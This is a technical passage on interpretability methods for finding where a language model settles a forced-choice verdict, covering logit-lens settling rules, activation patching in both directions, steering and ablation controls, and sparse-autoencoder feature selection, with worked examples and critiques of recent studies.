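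The steepest-change rule needs no threshold, and it picks out a layer that may be worth testing by intervention. But it returns a layer even when the margin rises almost evenly across the layers, and the verdict may not change at the layer it returns. In the example, "Yes" already led by 0.9 before the big rise at layer 7.

The usual rule for probes, whose accuracy is only meaningful over many questions, is to choose the layer where accuracy levels off. This rule also needs a tolerance. Suppose a probe's accuracies at layers 1 to 8 are 0.52, 0.58, 0.66, 0.79, 0.91, 0.93, 0.94 and 0.94. The settling layer is 6 if accuracy must be within one point of its best, and 5 if it must be within three. A plateau can also start well after most of the improvement. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tests whether a model can locate a signal that the experimenters injected into its internal state at layer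 2. Accuracy through the logit lens was 28% at layer 4, close to chance, then 60% at layer 12 and 72% from layer 20 onward. Almost three quarters of the gain had come by layer 12, eight layers before the plateau.

The method used to read each layer matters as much as the rule for choosing the settling layer. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) studied a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data instead of text. On simple arithmetic relationships, a linear probe could recover the answer well from layer 5 on, while the logit lens converged on it only around layer 8. This is probably because the probe learns whatever format a layer uses, while the lens works only once the answer is in the output format.

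For a forced choice between two options, the lasting match is the best default because it needs no threshold, applies to single questions and is easy to interpret. The half-margin layer is a useful second measure. A large gap between the two shows that the readings favored the final answer many layers before the margin became large.

### Averages can hide the spread

With many questions, an analyst can either find each question's settling layer and summarize those layers, or average the readings across questions and apply a rule to the average curve. Averaging first can give a single, precise layer even when the questions settle at very different depths.

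Suppose that 40 out of 100 two-option questions switch to their final answer at layer 18, and five more switch at each layer from 19 to 30. The average rank of the final answer then falls by 0.40 at layer 18 and by 0.05 at each later layer. The steepest-change rule gives layer 18 for the whole set, although 60 of the questions settle later, some at layer 30.

The result can also move when the mix of questions changes, even if the model handles each question the same way. If a harder set has 20 questions that switch at layer 18 and 25 that switch at layer 23, the steepest fall moves to layer 23.

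Reporting the median settling layer with the range of the middle half of the questions avoids this, and a histogram is better still. Separating the questions by verdict also helps, because a default answer can split them into an early and a late group whose combined average falls at a layer where hardly any question settles. Some spread is normal. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) used the logit lens on six open models and found that tokens settled late in most of them, though the layer varied from token to token.

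### The hard decision layer

*The Hard Decision Layer* makes the strongest claim about where models settle. It claims that each model commits to its answer to a multiple-choice question at one fixed layer. The study covers four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and four benchmarks: CommonsenseQA, QASC, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. It draws 100 random questions from each benchmark and cuts each question to four options. The prompt ends in "The correct option is: (", so the next token should be a letter.

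At every layer, the logit lens ranks the four letters from 1 to 4. The study then averages the rank of the model's final choice over all the questions. The hard decision layer is the layer at which this average falls most, so the study applies the steepest-change rule to a dataset average.

| Model | Hard decision layer | CommonsenseQA accuracy: before, after, final | Average rank of the eventual answer at that layer | Questions on which it did not yet lead |
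|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4B | 25 of 36 | 0.26, 0.87, 0.86 | 1.01–1.09 | 1–7% |
| Mistral, 7B | 20 of 32 | 0.45, 0.68, 0.76 | 1.32–1.50 | 17–42% |
| Llama, 8B | 18 of 32 | 0.24, 0.63, 0.80 | 1.42–1.97 | 31–61% |
| Granite, 2B | 32 of 40 | 0.30, 0.56, 0.72 | 1.56–1.90 | 30–59% |

The last two columns give ranges across the four benchmarks. The last column is calculated from the study's averages and standard deviations and is not reported there.

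Qwen shows the clearest effect. On CommonsenseQA, the average rank of its eventual answer fell from 2.42 to 1.01 at layer 25, and its accuracy rose from 0.26, near chance, to 0.87. Accuracy did not improve over the last eleven layers. It is unclear whether the accuracy figures are averages over all the layers before and after the boundary or values at the two layers on either side of it, because the paper's captions are inconsistent. The ranks come from the two adjacent layers.

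The study then varies the set-up. Qwen and Llama each received one round of fine-tuning on 8,000 to 10,000 questions per benchmark, using low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The settling layer stayed the same in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. Giving QASC questions three or five options instead of four did not move the layer in either model.

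The third is the style of the labels. The layer stayed the same when Arabic or Roman numerals replaced the letters, but the boundary was softer with Roman numerals. Qwen's accuracy with Roman numerals was 0.57 after the boundary and 0.77 at the end, compared with 0.70 and 0.72 with letters. In a brief test on free text, where Qwen solved mathematical word problems, the top-ranked token also tended to stabilize around layer 25, while lower-ranked tokens showed no clear pattern.

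Anyone who wants to repeat the measurement should follow the study's verbal definition, not its formula, which reads

$$\ell_{HDL} = \arg\max_{\ell}\left[\overline{\mathrm{rank}}_{\ell}(1) - \overline{\mathrm{rank}}_{\ell-1}(1)\right]$$

Here $\overline{\mathrm{rank}}_{\ell}(1)$ is the average rank at layer $\ell$ of the answer that ends up first. When that answer moves toward first place, its rank number falls and the bracket is negative. For Qwen on CommonsenseQA at layer 25, the bracket equals −1.41. As written, the formula would pick the layer where the eventual answer drops furthest in the ranking. Swapping the two terms corrects this, and the published results fit the corrected version.

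### Is the layer fixed by the architecture?

*The Hard Decision Layer* describes the settling layer as a natural property of the architecture. Its results show that the layer is fairly stable for a given model and question format, but not that the architecture sets it.

The settling layer can vary even within one model. On SuperGPQA, Llama's settling layer moved from 18 to 23, then returned to 18 after fine-tuning. Granite's moved from 32 to 33 on the same benchmark. Llama's shift may be due more to the rule than to the model. Its steepest fall in average rank was 0.53 on SuperGPQA, compared with 0.75 to 1.02 on the other three benchmarks. If the falls at layers 18 and 23 were similar in size, a few of the 100 questions could determine which was larger. Resampling the questions many times and repeating the calculation would show how often each layer has the larger fall.

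The fine-tuning test is also weaker evidence about architecture than it looks, because a fine-tuned model starts from the original weights. If the layer doesn't move, the original training could be the reason just as well as the architecture. Llama's hard decision layer is 18 and Mistral's is 20, though both models have 32 layers. A better test would train the same architecture several times from different random starting weights and compare their hard decision layers.

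*The Hard Decision Layer* also reports that the layer comes earlier in larger models, at 56% of the depth in the 8-billion-parameter model, 62.5% at 7 billion, 69% at 4 billion and 80% at 2 billion. But with only four models, this order would occur by chance one time in 24. The models also come from different developers. The two smaller ones have more layers (36 and 40 instead of 32), so the trend fits the number of layers about as well as it fits the number of parameters.

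The larger difficulty is that many questions had not settled by the hard decision layer. On MMLU-Pro, the average rank of Llama's eventual answer at layer 18 was 1.97, with a standard deviation of 1.05. These figures imply that another option was still ahead on between about 47% and 61% of the questions. At the high end of that range, the eventual answer ranks first on 39% of the questions, second on 43% and fourth on 18%. At the low end, it ranks first on 53%, third on 44% and fourth on 3%. Under the lasting-match rule, all the questions on which another option was ahead settle after layer 18, as do any on which the eventual answer led at layer 18 but later lost the lead.

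For Qwen, the same calculation leaves 1% to 7%, so layer 25 is where nearly all of its readings come to match the final answer. In the other three models, the hard decision layer is better described as the layer with the largest single change, because the readings continue to shift for several more layers. These later shifts also matter for the study's suggestion that developers could remove the later layers, up to 44% of them in Llama, and keep competitive accuracy. Llama's accuracy after the boundary was 14 to 17 points below its final accuracy on three of the four benchmarks.

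A sharp boundary in the lens readings doesn't prove that the model chose its answer there. The study tracks only the capital letters, so it would miss an option that the middle layers represent in another form. A model might pick an answer by its content at layer 15 and attach the letter to it at layer 18. The logit lens would then show chance accuracy until layer 18, just as if the model had decided there. The sharper boundary with familiar labels fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. A probe trained on the model's final choices, or a patch at layer 15, could help show whether the model chose at layer 15 or layer 18.

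### Half-margin readings of moral judgments

Liga and colleagues report half-margin results for a different kind of verdict. They compare two versions of a phrase, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground", which the model continues with a word of approval or disapproval. Each version's score is the total probability of 14 positive words minus that of 14 negative ones. The gap, which serves as the margin, is the better version's score minus the worse version's.

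In the Llama and Qwen models, the Jacobian lens showed the gap passing its halfway mark between 60% and 90% of the way through the layers. The two Gemma models passed it late, and the base version of Gemma-2B passed it only at the output. Moral judgments did not form consistently earlier or later than judgments of manners, prudence, or good and bad fortune.

These readings cover only eight of the study's 14 models, those with up to 3 billion parameters, because fitting the lens to the larger ones exceeded the computing budget. The very late result for Gemma-2B may also be due more to the lens than to the model. In all 14 models, patching recovered half of the gap at or before 0.80 of the depth.

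The two studies differ in rule, lens, models and answer format, so the overlap between the range of 60% to 90% and the 56% to 80% for the hard decision layers does not show that they agree. The eight-layer example shows that changing the rule alone can move a result by more than half the depth of a model.

Liga and colleagues also observed a late swing in the logit-lens reading, which they leave unexplained. On prompts with the better version of a phrase, the reading often moved toward the negative words, reached its lowest point at a median of 0.8 to 0.95 of the network's depth, and recovered by the output. Most of the swing was common to both versions. With "morally" in the prompt, the gap between the two versions' scores dipped by at most a third as much as the better version's score did.

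The choice of quantity can therefore matter as much as the choice of rule. Whenever the score turns negative, the lasting match applied to a single prompt puts the settling layer after this late swing, where the reading stops favouring disapproval of that phrase. The half-margin rule applied to the gap can put it much earlier, where the model has built up half of its preference between the two phrases.

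## Testing the layer by intervention

To learn whether the state at a layer affects the verdict, an investigator has to change that state and let the model finish its computation. Activation patching replaces the state with one copied from another run. Steering pushes the state along a chosen direction, and ablation removes a chosen direction from it.

### The patching procedure

Patching needs two prompts that differ as little as possible but lead to opposite verdicts, such as "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" The procedure has four steps:

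1. Run the first prompt (the source), record its verdict margin and save the residual stream at every layer.
2. Run the second prompt (the destination) and record its margin.
3. Run the second prompt again, but overwrite the state at one layer and one token position with the saved source state. Let the later layers run as usual and record the new margin.
4. Repeat step 3 for every layer and position of interest, and then for many pairs of prompts.

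The usual summary is the share of the gap between the two margins that the patch recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{destination}}}{m_{\text{source}} - m_{\text{destination}}}$$

Suppose the margin of "Yes" over "No" is 3.0 for Canberra and −2.0 for Sydney, and patching layer 18 of the Sydney run raises its margin to 0.5. The patch moves the margin by 2.5, so it recovers half of the 5.0 gap between the two runs. The verdict also flips from "No" to "Yes", because the margin is now positive.

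Whether a patch flips the verdict depends on the direction of the patch as well as the share of the gap it recovers. In this example, any patch from the Canberra run into the Sydney run flips the verdict if it recovers more than 40% of the gap. A patch from the Sydney run into the Canberra run that recovers half the gap lowers the margin from 3.0 to 0.5, so the verdict stays "Yes". It is therefore best to patch in both directions and report both the share and the flips.

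The two directions can also differ because of how the model combines facts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with logic gates. Suppose a model approves only applicants who are both adults and residents, and stores the two facts in separate places. Copying "adult" alone into the run of a non-resident child changes nothing, because the applicant is still a non-resident. Copying "child" into the run of an adult resident changes the decision. If either fact were enough for approval, the pattern would be reversed. An investigator who patches in only one direction can therefore miss both facts.

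Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure a patch's effect by the logit difference (the verdict margin), as do Zhang and Nanda (2023) in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. This measure registers partial effects that a count of flips would miss, but it can also make damage look like recovery. If a patch simply disrupts the model until the two logits are equal, the margin in the example rises from −2.0 to 0, which counts as 40% recovery. Checking the two logits separately helps to catch this, as does a control patch that contains no relevant information.

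*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is a careful example of this kind of test. The models chose between answering a question themselves and giving up some of their score to consult an expert. The researchers used 128 questions to choose which layers to patch, then tested those layers on 512 others, patching in both directions. As controls, they replaced a state with itself, which should change nothing, and subtracted the effect of random disturbances of equal size. In 18 of 36 comparisons across three models, patching moved the margin as predicted in both directions after correction for multiple tests. The count would probably have been higher if the effect had not been required to hold in both directions and on fresh questions.

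Patching traces only the difference between the two prompts, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, so the choice of prompts limits what it can find. With the Canberra and Sydney pair, patching can locate information about the city, but not the computation that recognizes a question about capitals, because both runs share it.

### The trap of position

At the decision position, a patch in the last layer always recovers the whole gap, because the model computes its verdict from that state alone. Success there is uninformative, so the useful measurement is how early in the network patching starts to work. For this position, You et al. considered only layers up to 90% of the depth.

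When a patch in an early layer has no effect, the relevant information may still be in the model at another token position. After layer 3, for example, the difference between "Canberra" and "Sydney" may exist only at the city's own token, because attention has not yet moved it to the decision position. The states at the final colon are then nearly identical in the two runs, so swapping them does nothing. Lincroft and colleagues also conclude from an unchanged output that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere.

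A successful patch at another token can also mislead. Patching the city's token in the first layer is almost the same as editing the question, so it will probably flip the verdict even though the model has decided nothing yet. Patching all positions at once doesn't help either. If the prompts have the same length, the rest of the computation repeats the source run.

*For What Reason?* (2026) shows information arriving at the last token. Its test sentences contain "so" or "yet", which determines whether "able" or "unable" should follow. In a LLaMA model, patching the attention output at that connecting word affected the answer in early-to-middle layers, while patching it at the last token affected the answer in later layers. Copying the whole state at the last token had little effect in the lower layers, then flipped the decision around layer 15. Someone who tested only the last token at layer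 8 might have wrongly concluded that the model had not yet processed the connecting word.

The position where patching has an effect can also differ between models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) looks for the position where models plan a rhyme. In the Llama-3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, patching the last word of the first line had peak effects of 0.85 to 0.91, while the effect of patching the line break after it never rose above noise. In Gemma-3, patching the line break had no effect in the smaller models, but the effect reached 0.63 in the model with 27 billion parameters.

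Some patches fail because of the model's architecture. In Gemma-4-E4B, the last 18 of the 42 layers reuse attention data from earlier layers. You et al. point out that from layer 23 on, later layers use only the state at the last position, so patches at earlier positions cannot work. The safest design is to sweep over positions as well as layers and report failed patches as "no effect at this position".

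### Steering and ablation

Patching replaces thousands of numbers at once. To test one direction, such as the direction a probe has learned, an investigator can steer along it or ablate it. With $\hat{u}$ for the direction, scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ for the strength of the push, the two operations are

$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha\,\hat{u} \qquad\qquad h_{\text{ablated}} = h - (\hat{u}\cdot h)\,\hat{u}$$

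An intervention needs a control, because a large enough push in any direction can change an output. The standard control repeats the operation with a random direction at the same strength. When the intervention ablates components, the control ablates the same number of randomly chosen ones. Mukherjee and Sitaram used this control when they switched off the attention heads most responsible for their judges' position bias. The bias fell by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% when they switched off random heads.

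Ablation can also reverse an effect. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the directions that carried answer length, the bias toward longer answers went from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight bias toward shorter ones. The judges' agreement with human labels did not change, so the intervention did not make their verdicts more accurate. Overwriting a component with zeros is riskier than removing a direction because it can put the model in a state it never reaches on its own. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for models that score answers, lists this risk among the limitations of patching.

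A null result from steering or ablation is weak evidence, because later layers can undo a change. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering at a single layer, chosen because probes did well there, did not change the model's behaviour. The paper found that the change faded within a few layers, while steering a range of layers did affect the output. Ablation has a similar problem, because other attention heads can take over when one is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that these backup heads make up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a head that normally adds 1.0 to the margin would appear to add only 0.3.

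### Causal decision depth in the judge study

Mukherjee and Sitaram intervened on 41 of their judge models. They ran each item with its two answers swapped, then copied the state at the decision position from that run into the original run at each of ten depths. They counted a depth as successful if the verdict changed on more than half of 8 to 12 items. The causal decision depth is the shallowest successful depth. Two judges had no successful depth or lacked the other measurement, which left 39 for the comparison with the lens.

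Patching gave an earlier depth than the lens in 34 of the 39 cases, with a median of 0.58 of the depth against 0.91, a difference of about a third of the network. The coarse grid doesn't explain this difference. If patching starts to work between two of the ten depths, the method records the later one, so the grid makes causal decision depth look later than it is. The small number of items has the opposite effect. A patch that truly flips 40% of verdicts should not count as a success, but with eight items it will flip at least five about 17% of the time. Because the method takes the shallowest success, each depth with such a patch is another chance to record an onset that is too early. The difference is probably too large to be an accident of this kind, but the median of 0.58 could easily be off by a tenth, and the values for single judges are less reliable.

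The swapped-answer design also requires judges that pick the same answer in either order. If a judge picks "A" in both orders, the source and destination have the same verdict, so patching between them can't be expected to flip it. Position bias can therefore make a judge's causal decision depth look late or leave it undefined.

For judges that scored a single answer against a rubric, Mukherjee and Sitaram located the decision at 0.9 to 1.0 of the network's depth, which they interpret as the decision forming later than in paired comparisons. This is weak evidence, because patching must succeed at the end of the network whatever happens in earlier layers. The score could also form earlier at other token positions and produce the same result. Single-answer scoring has no second answer to swap, so the runs must differ in some other way than they do in the paired comparisons.

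### How a layer can fix a verdict before a lens can read it

A lens and a linear probe both compute weighted sums of the numbers in a state. Later layers can also compute nonlinear functions of those numbers, so they can use information that a lens or linear probe misses.

Suppose two entries in a middle layer's state are each either +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and a later MLP favours "Yes" when their signs match and "No" when they differ. Neither entry is informative alone, because each is positive in half of the "Yes" cases and half of the "No" cases. A weighted sum of the two can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. But copying both entries into another run makes the MLP favour the same answer there. Patching would therefore succeed at this layer, while a linear reader could succeed only after the MLP.

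*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports a gap of this kind in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. On one family of prompts involving sequences, a nonlinear probe found the right token with 91% accuracy at layer 5, while the logit lens could not find it until layer 20, with 60% accuracy. The probe's result doesn't prove that the model had the answer at layer 5, because a nonlinear probe can compute an answer from other information in the state. A trained linear probe might also have found the answer earlier than the lens did.

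The same caution applies to patching. A judge's middle layer might encode two facts, that the essay about trade is better and that it comes second, without having combined them into "B". Copying that state would still flip the verdict, because the later layers would combine the two facts. So causal decision depth marks where the state contains enough to determine the verdict, which may be well before the model computes it. Mukherjee and Sitaram acknowledge that the decision may form gradually over several layers.

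### Attribution is a poor substitute for intervention

Patching every component of a large model takes many runs, but direct logit attribution needs only one. It multiplies what each attention head or MLP adds to the residual stream by the difference between the two options' rows in the unembedding matrix. The result is that component's direct contribution to the margin, ignoring the final normalization.

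Mukherjee and Sitaram compared this attribution ranking of components with the ranking from knocking out each component and rerunning the model. The correlation across 41 judges was only 0.31, and it was below 0.5 for 95% of the judges. Attribution peaked at layer 30, while causal effect peaked at layer 18.

Indirect effects explain much of the difference. Suppose a head at layer 12 adds 0.2 to the margin directly, and an MLP at layer 20 responds to the head's output by adding another 0.9. Removing the head lowers the margin by 1.1, but attribution assigns 0.2 to the head and 0.9 to the MLP. In this example, 82% of the head's effect is indirect, the same share that Mukherjee and Sitaram measured for the bias in their judges' verdicts. Attribution assigns each contribution to the last component in a chain, so it favours late layers. An attribution peak at layer 30 is therefore poor evidence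 that the decision settles there.

Knockout isn't a perfect reference either, since backup heads can hide a component's importance. The random control matters here too. In models that output a score instead of a verdict, Mukherjee and Sitaram at first found a correlation of about 0.97 between attribution and causal effect. A check with random heads showed that this was an artifact, and the corrected correlation was 0.32.

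### The best layer to read and the best layer to steer

Many researchers steer at the layer where a probe is most accurate. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested this practice on three models that accept text, audio and images. They steered the models toward an emotion such as joy and used a separate classifier to measure the emotion in the generated text.

In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 27, steering had its greatest effect at layer 19. Probe accuracy reached 95% of its maximum at layer 20. In the median case, the word for the emotion entered the logit lens's top 50 tokens at layer 23. The paper's explanation is that steering works best once the model has formed a stable representation but has not yet turned it into a choice of token.

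The order of the first two is uncertain, because the best layer for steering moved between 18 and 20 depending on the steering strength and the averaging method. The gap between these layers and layer 23 is more convincing, because the lens ranked the word around ten-thousandth until layer 23, when it rose to the top within one layer.

| Model | Layers | Probe most accurate at | Steering strongest at |
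|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

The 26-fold gap that Wang and colleagues report in Qwen compares steering at four middle layers with steering only at layer 27. When a single layer was steered, the increase in joy was 0.15 at layer 18 and 0.02 at layer 27, a sevenfold difference, and the confidence interval for layer 18 just included zero. Steering in a random direction at layer 27 also gave an increase of 0.02. A weak effect at layer 27 is not surprising, because it is the last layer and no later layers process the change.

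They also call the best region for steering an "architectural invariant", because it falls between 48% and 74% of the depth in all three models. Three models is a small sample for such a claim, and MiniCPM is a doubtful case because steering four of its layers toward joy had no significant effect. Its peak at layer 19 may just be the highest point of a nearly flat curve.

In the judge study, by contrast, the effect of steering on the verdict kept growing with depth, from a slope of 0.13 at 20% of the depth to 0.47 at 50% and 1.70 at 90%. The tasks may explain the difference, since a verdict is one token, which late steering can change directly through the logits, while the tone of a passage depends on many tokens, and earlier steering can influence more of the computation behind them. No fixed depth is therefore best for steering in general. For a forced choice, the investigator should sweep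 the layers and measure the effect on the verdict margin itself.

### Language before content

Patching can also separate parts of a decision that appear together in the output. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used it to test whether a model settles first on what to say or on which language to use. They took passages that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, but badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the state at the last token of the prompt from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time.

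The main control was a state from a successful run on a different passage. If this works as well as the matching state, the layer is supplying something that all successful runs share. In Gemma-3-4B, both states had the same effect at layer 16. The output switched to English, and the gain from patching in overlap with the English reference translation rose from about 8 points at layer 15 to 28.5 on a 100-point scale. The passage's content began to matter at layer 17, where only the matching state improved translations that were already in the right language.

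A four-option reading test gave the same layer for content. The test used questions that the model answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. Copying the state from the correctly answered version into the other version gave an accuracy of 0.22 at layer 16 and 0.71 at layer 17. Copying states from other questions gave 0.26, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing.

| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Specific other language |
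|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The order is the same in all three models, but the first two stages are only one layer apart, and in Llama the change builds gradually over several layers. The last column is less certain because, for closely related languages such as Norwegian and Swedish, the best patch switched only about one output in ten. Qian and Scherrer caution that a failed patch at the last token doesn't show that the signal is missing, since other positions may carry it.

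The same control could help with yes/no verdicts, such as the one on the Sydney question. An investigator could patch in a state from "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and, separately, one from an unrelated question that the model also answers "Yes". If only the Canberra state flips the verdict, the layer probably holds information about the city that later layers still have to evaluate. If both states flip it, the layer probably holds the answer "Yes". The first layer where the unrelated state flips the verdict would be a better estimate of when the model has worked out its answer than causal decision depth alone.

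### What remains unproved about use

A successful patch of the whole state doesn't show which of the state's many directions mattered. Steering along a probe's direction tests that direction alone, but success shows only that later layers respond to it. In ordinary runs, the state may hardly vary along that direction, or may vary for reasons unrelated to the decision.

The direction may also represent something other than what it is labeled as. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes probes trained to distinguish a model's correct judgments from its incorrect ones about whether one statement follows from another. The models got nearly all the contradictions wrong and the entailments right, so a probe could do well by detecting which answer the model was about to give. Steering along such a direction could push the model toward one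 answer without affecting its reasoning about the statements.

A closer test patches only the part of the state that lies along the direction, so the change is no larger than the natural difference between two runs:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{destination}} + \big(\hat{u}\cdot(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{destination}})\big)\,\hat{u}$$

Suppose patching the whole state at layer 18 recovers 50% of the gap, patching only the probe's direction recovers 45%, and patching a random direction recovers 1%. The probe's direction then carries most of what the full patch transferred. If patching it recovers only 3%, the direction predicts the verdict but contributes little to it at this layer and position.

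Even a 45% recovery would not show that the model normally relies on the direction, because a second copy of the information might be enough to produce the same verdict without it. The investigator could check this by ablating the direction in the source run. The result would also hold only for prompts like those tested, since the model might process a different kind of question in another way.

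## Finding the sparse autoencoder features that carry the decision

To patch along a single direction, an investigator first needs a direction to test. A probe provides one for each label the investigator thinks to train it on, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides tens of thousands without labels. The investigator then searches the SAE's directions for the few that track the verdict.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

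Researchers train an SAE on the saved states of one layer, while the model itself stays frozen. The encoder turns a state $h$ into a long list of activations $z$, and the decoder rebuilds the state from them:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\,d_i$$

The function $f$ sets most activations to zero, so $z$ is a sparse code. Each feature $i$ has its own direction $d_i$, usually scaled to length 1. The dictionary has many more features than the state has entries. This reflects the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts than its state has entries by giving each concept a direction and using only a few directions at a time. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 32 features per entry of the state, or 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B. Training each SAE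 took about 12 hours on one graphics processor.

The classic training loss trades accuracy against sparsity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

Suppose a state has two entries, 3.1 and 3.9, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions together reproduce the state exactly, with activations of 3.1 and 3.9. The third alone, with an activation of 5.0, gives (3.0, 4.0), a squared error of 0.02. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the loss is 0.70 with two features and 0.52 with one, so training favours the single feature. If $\lambda$ is 0.005, the losses are 0.035 and 0.045, so training favours the two features. What counts as one feature in an SAE therefore depends partly on $\lambda$, which its developers choose.

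The penalty also shrinks activations that should be large. Many newer SAEs avoid this by building the sparsity into $f$. TopK keeps the $K$ largest activations at each position and sets the rest to zero, so a zero may mean only that $K$ other features were stronger there. JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold, sets activations below it to zero and passes larger ones through unchanged.

Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs on web pages, which contain few tokens like the marker that opens a chat model's turn. An SAE trained on such text may therefore reconstruct the decision position worse than its average score suggests.

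### Where feature labels come from

The features of a new SAE are numbered but unlabeled. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that researchers usually label a feature by showing another language model some texts that activate it strongly and some that don't, then asking what the first group has in common. They can then score the label by how often a model using it correctly predicts whether other texts activate the feature.

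A label based on top examples describes the text on which a feature is active, but not what the model does with the feature. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) therefore treat a feature as a pair of operations, one that reads from the residual stream through the encoder and one that writes to it through the decoder, and the label covers only the first.

### Selecting decision features

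The investigator first searches a few layers on either side of the settling layer, where SAEs are available. The search should include layers near the causal decision depth, because features that appear only after the settling layer may just repeat an answer the model has already reached. For each question, the investigator saves the feature activations at the decision position and the model's verdict. Some studies average activations over a whole passage, which works for detecting whether the passage mentions something. For a verdict, averaging would include positions where the model cannot yet see the whole question.

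The next step is to rank the features by how well each predicts the verdict on training items. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) ranks them by the difference in average activation between the two classes. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) ranks them by how far their AUROC is from 0.5. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen "Yes" item has a higher activation than a randomly chosen "No" item, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value near 0 is as informative as one near 1 because the feature is then more active on "No" items.

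Ranking features by difference in averages can give a very different order from ranking them by AUROC. Suppose one feature has an activation of 50 on 10% of "Yes" items and zero on all other items. Its difference in averages is 5.0, but its AUROC is only 0.55. Another feature has an activation of 2.0 on 90% of "Yes" items and 10% of "No" items, and zero on the rest. Its difference is 1.6 and its AUROC is 0.90. AUROC is the better guide to a decision feature because a few very large activations don't inflate it.

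The investigator then fixes the selection and scores it on new items. This step is essential with a large dictionary. If 65,536 features varied independently of the verdict, the best would still reach an AUROC of about 0.75 by chance on 100 training items, half "Yes" and half "No". Features that are nearly always zero would reach lower scores by chance, but the best training score would still be too high.

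Zhang and Ashley used this procedure to test whether SAE features in three small models mark 26 legally relevant facts, such as the plaintiff's failure to take security measures, in short passages about trade-secret disputes. On held-out passages at a middle layer, the best single feature averaged an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.95 and the best five about 0.99, while five random features averaged 0.53 to 0.58. In one model, they also resampled the training passages to see whether the same features ranked highest.

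However, a classifier that saw only words and word pairs also scored close to 1.0, so the features may reflect the wording. A study of verdicts would benefit from the same comparison, to measure how well the words of the prompt alone predict the answer.

The published list of features also shows why a good score isn't enough to establish what a feature represents. In each of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B, one feature was the best single marker both for the information being available from public sources and for the plaintiff having disclosed it in a public forum. That feature probably tracks something broader, such as public availability.

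Reading a feature's top examples helps catch this, especially if they include both ordinary text and items from the study. It is just as useful to count how often the feature is active in each condition, including cases where the verdict and the correct answer differ.

The last step is to intervene. To set feature $i$ to a chosen value $v$, the investigator adds the difference along its direction:

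$$h_{\text{edited}} = h + (v - z_i)\,d_i$$

Setting a feature's activation to zero ablates it, and setting it to a high value from its normal range amplifies it. This edit leaves the rest of the state unchanged. Replacing the state with an edited reconstruction would also remove whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and the effect of that loss would be hard to separate from the effect of the feature. A fair control applies the same edit to another feature of similar strength active at the same position.

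### How much a feature adds to the margin

The decoder direction gives a quick estimate of a feature's effect, without another run. With $w_{\text{Yes}}$ and $w_{\text{No}}$ for the two options' rows in the unembedding matrix, the direct contribution of feature $i$ to the margin is

$$c_i = z_i\; d_i \cdot (w_{\text{Yes}} - w_{\text{No}})$$

Suppose a feature's activation is 4.0 and its direction has a projection of 0.3 on the difference between the option vectors. The feature directly contributes 4.0 × 0.3 = 1.2 to the margin between the options. If the final margin is 3.0, that is 40% of it.

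This figure leaves out the final normalization. The normalization's learned weights belong in the option vectors before the projection. The normalization also divides the whole state by a number that depends on everything in that state, so this divisor has to come from the actual run. If it is 1.5 for this prompt, the contribution falls from 1.2 to 0.8, or 27% of the margin.

Like direct logit attribution, the estimate leaves out indirect effects. Suppose the divisor is 1 and the estimate is 1.2. If ablating the feature lowers the margin from 3.0 to 1.0, the drop of 2.0 includes about 0.8 that later layers were adding in response to it. If the margin falls only to 2.6, later layers have made up for about 0.8 of the loss. The projection is therefore best used to decide which features to ablate.

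Contributions from different layers should not be added together, because much of what an SAE detects at layer 20 is still in the residual stream at layer 21, where another SAE will detect it again.

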